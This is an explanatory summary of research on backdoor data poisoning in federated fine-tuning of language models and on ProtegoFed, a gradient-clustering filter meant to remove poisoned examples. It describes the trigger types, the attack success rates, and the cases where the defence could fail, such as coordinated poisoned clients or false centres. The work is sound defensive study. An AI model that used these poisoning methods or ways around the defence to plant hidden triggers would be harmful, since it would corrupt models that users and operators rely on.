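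Aggregation defences compare clients, so they have few differences to use when every client has a similar share of poisoned data. In tests with 25 clients and 10% of each client's data poisoned, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean usually left the attack success rate above 90%. A purification method might still work on the finished model, but Zhao and colleagues compared only aggregation rules and methods that filter or clean individual examples.

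A filter can also fail when the data is split among clients. GraCeFul, a filter for centrally stored data, groups examples by the changes they would make to the model and removes those that look poisoned. When question-and-answer data from WebQA was divided among ten clients, it found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. The attack success rate afterwards was between 22% and 92%. The groups were often unreliable because each client had so few examples. On one client, the filter found none of the poisoned examples, and on another, it removed many clean ones.

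ProtegoFed lets clients share information about their groups without sharing examples. It runs once, before training:

1. Each client calculates the gradient for every example in one LoRA module near the model's output. It converts each gradient into frequencies, which separate slow from fast patterns of variation, and groups similar examples.
2. It sends the server only the centre, or average, of its largest group.
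3. The server groups these centres, averages the largest group of them and sends the result back.
4. Each client adds this shared centre to its own data, groups the examples again and keeps only those in the same group as the centre.

Gradients help because poisoned examples all train the model to give the same answer, while clean examples train it to give many different ones. The shared centre helps clients with a lot of poisoned data. If 70% of a client's examples are poisoned, its largest group is probably the poisoned one, but a shared centre that comes mostly from clean data should fall within the smaller, clean group.

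Zhao and colleagues tested four attacks on each of four datasets with 25 clients. The triggers were single words, a sentence, a combination of words, and Biblical style. The table gives the ranges across the four attacks. "Found" is the share of poisoned examples that the filter identified.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | Found by GraCeFul | ASR after GraCeFul | Found by ProtegoFed | ASR after ProtegoFed |
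|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 21–98% | 68–83% | 30–80% | 92–100% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA | 48–100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CoQA | 97–100% | 72–92% | 1–94% | 100% | 0% |
| NQ | 99–100% | 82–96% | 1–20% | 99–100% | 0% |

The central filter worked perfectly on FreebaseQA, so splitting the data doesn't always cause it to fail. But ProtegoFed was much more reliable and also reduced the attack success rate to zero on nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Preparing the data took about 13 seconds.

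ProtegoFed's filter discards some clean examples. On the smallest model, the published scores imply that nearly half of the examples it removed were clean. But when none of the data was poisoned, ProtegoFed reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The method depends on the shared centre being clean. In one test, 60% of the clients had mostly poisoned data, and ProtegoFed still found 98.8% of the poisoned examples, compared with 11.1% without the shared centre. But those clients were split into two equal groups with different triggers, so the clean clients still formed the largest group. If all 60% had used the same trigger, the server might have chosen a poisoned centre and caused every client to keep the wrong examples.

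A malicious client could also send a false centre or skip the filtering. Zhao and colleagues leave this threat to aggregation defences and report that ProtegoFed can work alongside them. The server has to see each client's centre to group them, which ordinary secure aggregation would prevent.
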